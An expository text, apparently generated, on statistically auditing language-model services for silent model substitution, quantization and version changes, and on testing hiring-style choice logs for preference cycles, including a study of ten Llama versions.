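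For a single pair, detecting a change in choice frequency from 50% to 60% with 5% false alarms and 95% power takes about 640 answers in each batch. If the frequencies for all 190 pairs of 20 options start near 50% and each move by 10 percentage points, about 20 answers per pair in each batch give the same power, because the test adds up the small differences across pairs. If only the three pairs in one cycle change, from 60% to 40%, the test with 20 answers per pair detects the change less than 10% of the time. An auditor who suspects a particular cycle should therefore compare its three pairs directly.

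Gao and colleagues tested their method on written text, using 25 prompts with an average of ten completions each. At a 5% false alarm rate, the median power was 77.4% against models whose providers had watermarked the output or quantized the weights (stored them less precisely). The test was much weaker against the mildest form of quantization. It detected every swap of one model for another, except within the Llama family, where its power was about 75%. Among 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights.

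*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later found that the test's power to detect quantization in smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, no better than its false alarm rate. It also found large distances between copies of the same model running on different software, which could lead an auditor to report a substitution that never happened. Gao and colleagues had mostly tested larger distortions, so their test is useful for detecting a replaced model but unreliable for detecting a slightly altered one.

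Other methods get more information from each answer. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that takes one completion per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a trusted local copy. The test ranks the service's answer among the copy's answers by probability. If the models match, every rank is equally likely. The test needs a local copy, so it works only for models with available weights.

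| Method | Answers per check | What the tester needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 250 texts | Text only | 77.4% median power against quantization and watermarks |
| Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 | 10 first tokens | Token probabilities | AUC 0.915 on small changes |
| Chauvin and colleagues, 2026 | 15 first tokens | Temperature at or near zero | AUC 0.90 on small changes |

The AUC is the probability that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 means guessing. The two AUC figures come from different sets of models. On the models in the 2025 study, Gao and colleagues' method scored 0.67. Hourly testing at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $146 a year with their method and 14 cents with token probabilities. However, only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach disclosed those probabilities.

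### Anchor questions

An anchor question is one the tester repeats at regular intervals throughout the log. If the answers to it change, the tester knows roughly when the chooser changed and can split the log there.

Near ties are the best anchors for raising an alarm because they need the fewest repeats. A small change in the model's log-odds moves a frequency p by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), while chance variation is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). The number of answers needed to detect the change is therefore proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)). This is 4 for p = 0.5 and about 21 for p = 0.95, so an anchor that the model answers the same way 95% of the time needs about five times as many repeats as an exact tie.

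The advantage is far greater at temperature zero, and Chauvin and colleagues built their 2026 method on it. They look for prompts on which two tokens are tied as the most likely first token, so that repeated calls return both. After even a tiny change in the model, repeated calls usually return only one of them. They record 50 answers to each of five such prompts, then collect three new answers to each at every check.

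One prompt would not be enough, because even if the model has not changed, three answers to an evenly tied prompt all agree with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. The probability that this happens by chance on all five prompts is about one in 1,000. To avoid false alarms, the monitoring study also required the shift to last at least four days.

A firm that checks its anchors every day can use the betting method described earlier for growing logs. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) does this with e-values, which work like the stakes in those bets.

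A change in a near tie is weak evidence that a firm preference has changed. Chauvin and colleagues can often detect a single step of additional training, but one step might leave a model's ranking of candidates intact. A tester should therefore use near ties to detect a possible change, then repeat the pairs that matter. Steady answers to the anchor questions don't rule out a change either, because a router may send the anchors and the real questions to different models.

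### The cost of splitting the log

Splitting a log by version prevents false cycles but leaves fewer repeats for each test. The table starts from 352 answers per pair, the number needed to detect a preselected cycle of 60% majorities with 95% power.

| Versions with equal shares | Answers per pair for each version | Weakest cycle detectable with 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 352 | 60% on each pair |
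| 2 | 176 | 64% |
| 4 | 88 | 69% |
| 10 | 35 | 79% |

Testing several versions also calls for a correction for multiple tests, which raises the required frequencies further.

The auditor should merge two versions only if an equality test finds no difference between them and had enough power to detect any difference that could have created the cycle. A test with 88 answers in each batch, for example, would miss a change from 60% to 40% on a single pair about a quarter of the time.

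### The fewest rankings that explain a log

If nobody recorded the versions, the auditor can find the smallest number of rankings such that every logged choice fits at least one of them. Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler proposed this measure in 2002. To calculate it, the auditor sorts the choices into as few groups as possible, with no contradictions within any group.

The number of rankings needed to explain a log is almost useless when each choice is between two options. Any ranking and its reverse together explain every possible answer, because one of the two always places the model's pick higher. A pairwise log therefore never needs more than two rankings, even if it contains a million random answers.

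Longer menus can require more rankings. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler proved that with n options and one choice from every menu, n − 1 rankings are always enough to explain the choices. This is because we can set aside one option that the chooser did not pick from the full menu, and give each other option a ranking that puts it first and the set-aside option second. If the chooser picked one of the other options, that option's ranking explains the choice. If the chooser picked the set-aside option, the menu lacked at least one other option, and the missing option's ranking explains the choice. They also proved that as n grows, almost every pattern of choices needs all n − 1 rankings. So if two or three rankings explained a log of choices among 20 options, the log would be far from random.

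Ian Crawford and Krishna Pendakur applied the idea to spending in 2013. Finding the exact minimum number of rankings is slow for large logs, so they calculated a lower and an upper limit. If every two purchases in a set contradict each other, each purchase needs its own ranking, so the size of the set is a lower limit. To find an upper limit, the analyst takes the purchases in random order and adds each to an existing group if the group still satisfies GARP, or starts a new group if none does. The number of groups is the upper limit, and repeating the process with other orders may lower it. Four or five rankings were enough to explain all 500 observations in their survey data.

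In the four-week coffee and tea log, weeks 1 and 2 contradict each other, so explaining the log takes at least two rankings. Two are enough because weeks 2, 3 and 4 are consistent with one another. An update after week 1 could therefore account for every contradiction.

Taking the order of the choices into account makes the test stricter. If each update permanently replaces the old version, every version must answer an unbroken stretch of the log. The auditor can find the fewest stretches by reading from the start and beginning a new one whenever the next choice would create a contradiction. Suppose the three-line cycle about Avery, Blake and Casey appears ten times in a row, in the same order each time. Any three neighbouring lines form a cycle, so no stretch can be longer than two lines, and the 30 lines need 15 stretches. A defender who blames updates would have to claim that 14 updates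 happened during the test. Two rankings would be enough if a router could switch back and forth between them, but permanent updates could not do this.

### Ten versions of Llama

In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) kept model versions separate from the start. They tested six versions of Llama 2 and four of Llama 3, half of them base models and half trained further to chat or follow instructions. They published each version's revision ID, which identifies the exact files, so others can repeat the test on the same weights.

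Each version chose between gambles like Tversky's, in five sets of five. Song and colleagues presented every pair in both orders and six formats, and repeated each presentation with ten random seeds. This gave 60,000 choices, or 20 per pair for each version and format. They compared two models of consistent choice, weak stochastic transitivity and a mixture of rankings, with an unrestricted model that allowed any choice frequencies. They counted a violation when the data favoured the unrestricted model by a factor of more than about 3.

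Only 11 of the 600 comparisons met that standard. Ten were evidence against the mixture of rankings and one was evidence against weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 were in chat or instruct versions, and seven were in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred when the prompt gave the chances as percentages and the prizes with a dollar sign.

The small number of violations is reasonable evidence that these versions lacked strong cycles on these gambles, but 20 answers per pair would miss many weak ones. The published list of ten seeds contains one seed twice. If the experiment used that list, two of the 20 answers were repeats that added almost no information. Song and colleagues also combined the two presentation orders, which can cancel out position effects.

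The results support testing versions separately. If Song and colleagues had pooled all ten, Llama 3 8B Instruct would have supplied a tenth of the answers, and its violations could easily have been missed among the answers from the other nine. The pattern also suggests that chat or instruction training may make choices less consistent, though 11 violations concentrated in one model are too few to establish that.

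### A fixed model or the deployed service

Researchers usually want to audit a fixed model. A certificate of inconsistency for one snapshot remains true of that snapshot, and others can check it for as long as they have access. The developer can also trace the fault to that snapshot, because no router or change of version can explain it. In a *Feature Request* on OpenAI's forum, a user argues that reproducible research requires a dated snapshot whose behaviour will not change after researchers publish their results, but doesn't require the company to reveal the model's hidden system prompt.

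The argument for auditing the service rather than a single snapshot is that applicants face whatever combination of weights, system prompt, memory and routing handles their resume that day. A provider could pass an audit of one snapshot and send real applicants' resumes to another model. Similarly, when Chauvin and colleagues monitor a model, they do not try to distinguish a new model from new infrastructure, because any systematic change in the output can affect users.

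When a service replaces a poor ranking with a better one, the change is not a troubling inconsistency. The same is true when auction bidders revise their valuations. Counting every update as an inconsistency would discourage providers from correcting mistakes.

That objection is convincing for decisions made months apart but not for a single hiring round. Avery, Blake and Casey are competing for the same job, so the firm owes them the same standard, and changing versions halfway through is a fault even if the new version is better. The auditor should therefore treat the whole service as one chooser for that round. To show that a particular model has cyclic preferences, the auditor still needs to find a cycle within one version.

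A firm can make the two audits more alike by using one fixed model ID, one system prompt and no memory for the whole round. It should first check when the model will be retired. Claude Haiku 4.5 was still active in early December 2026, but Anthropic had promised to keep it only until 15 October, so a firm that started a three-month round with it could lose the model before the last interview.
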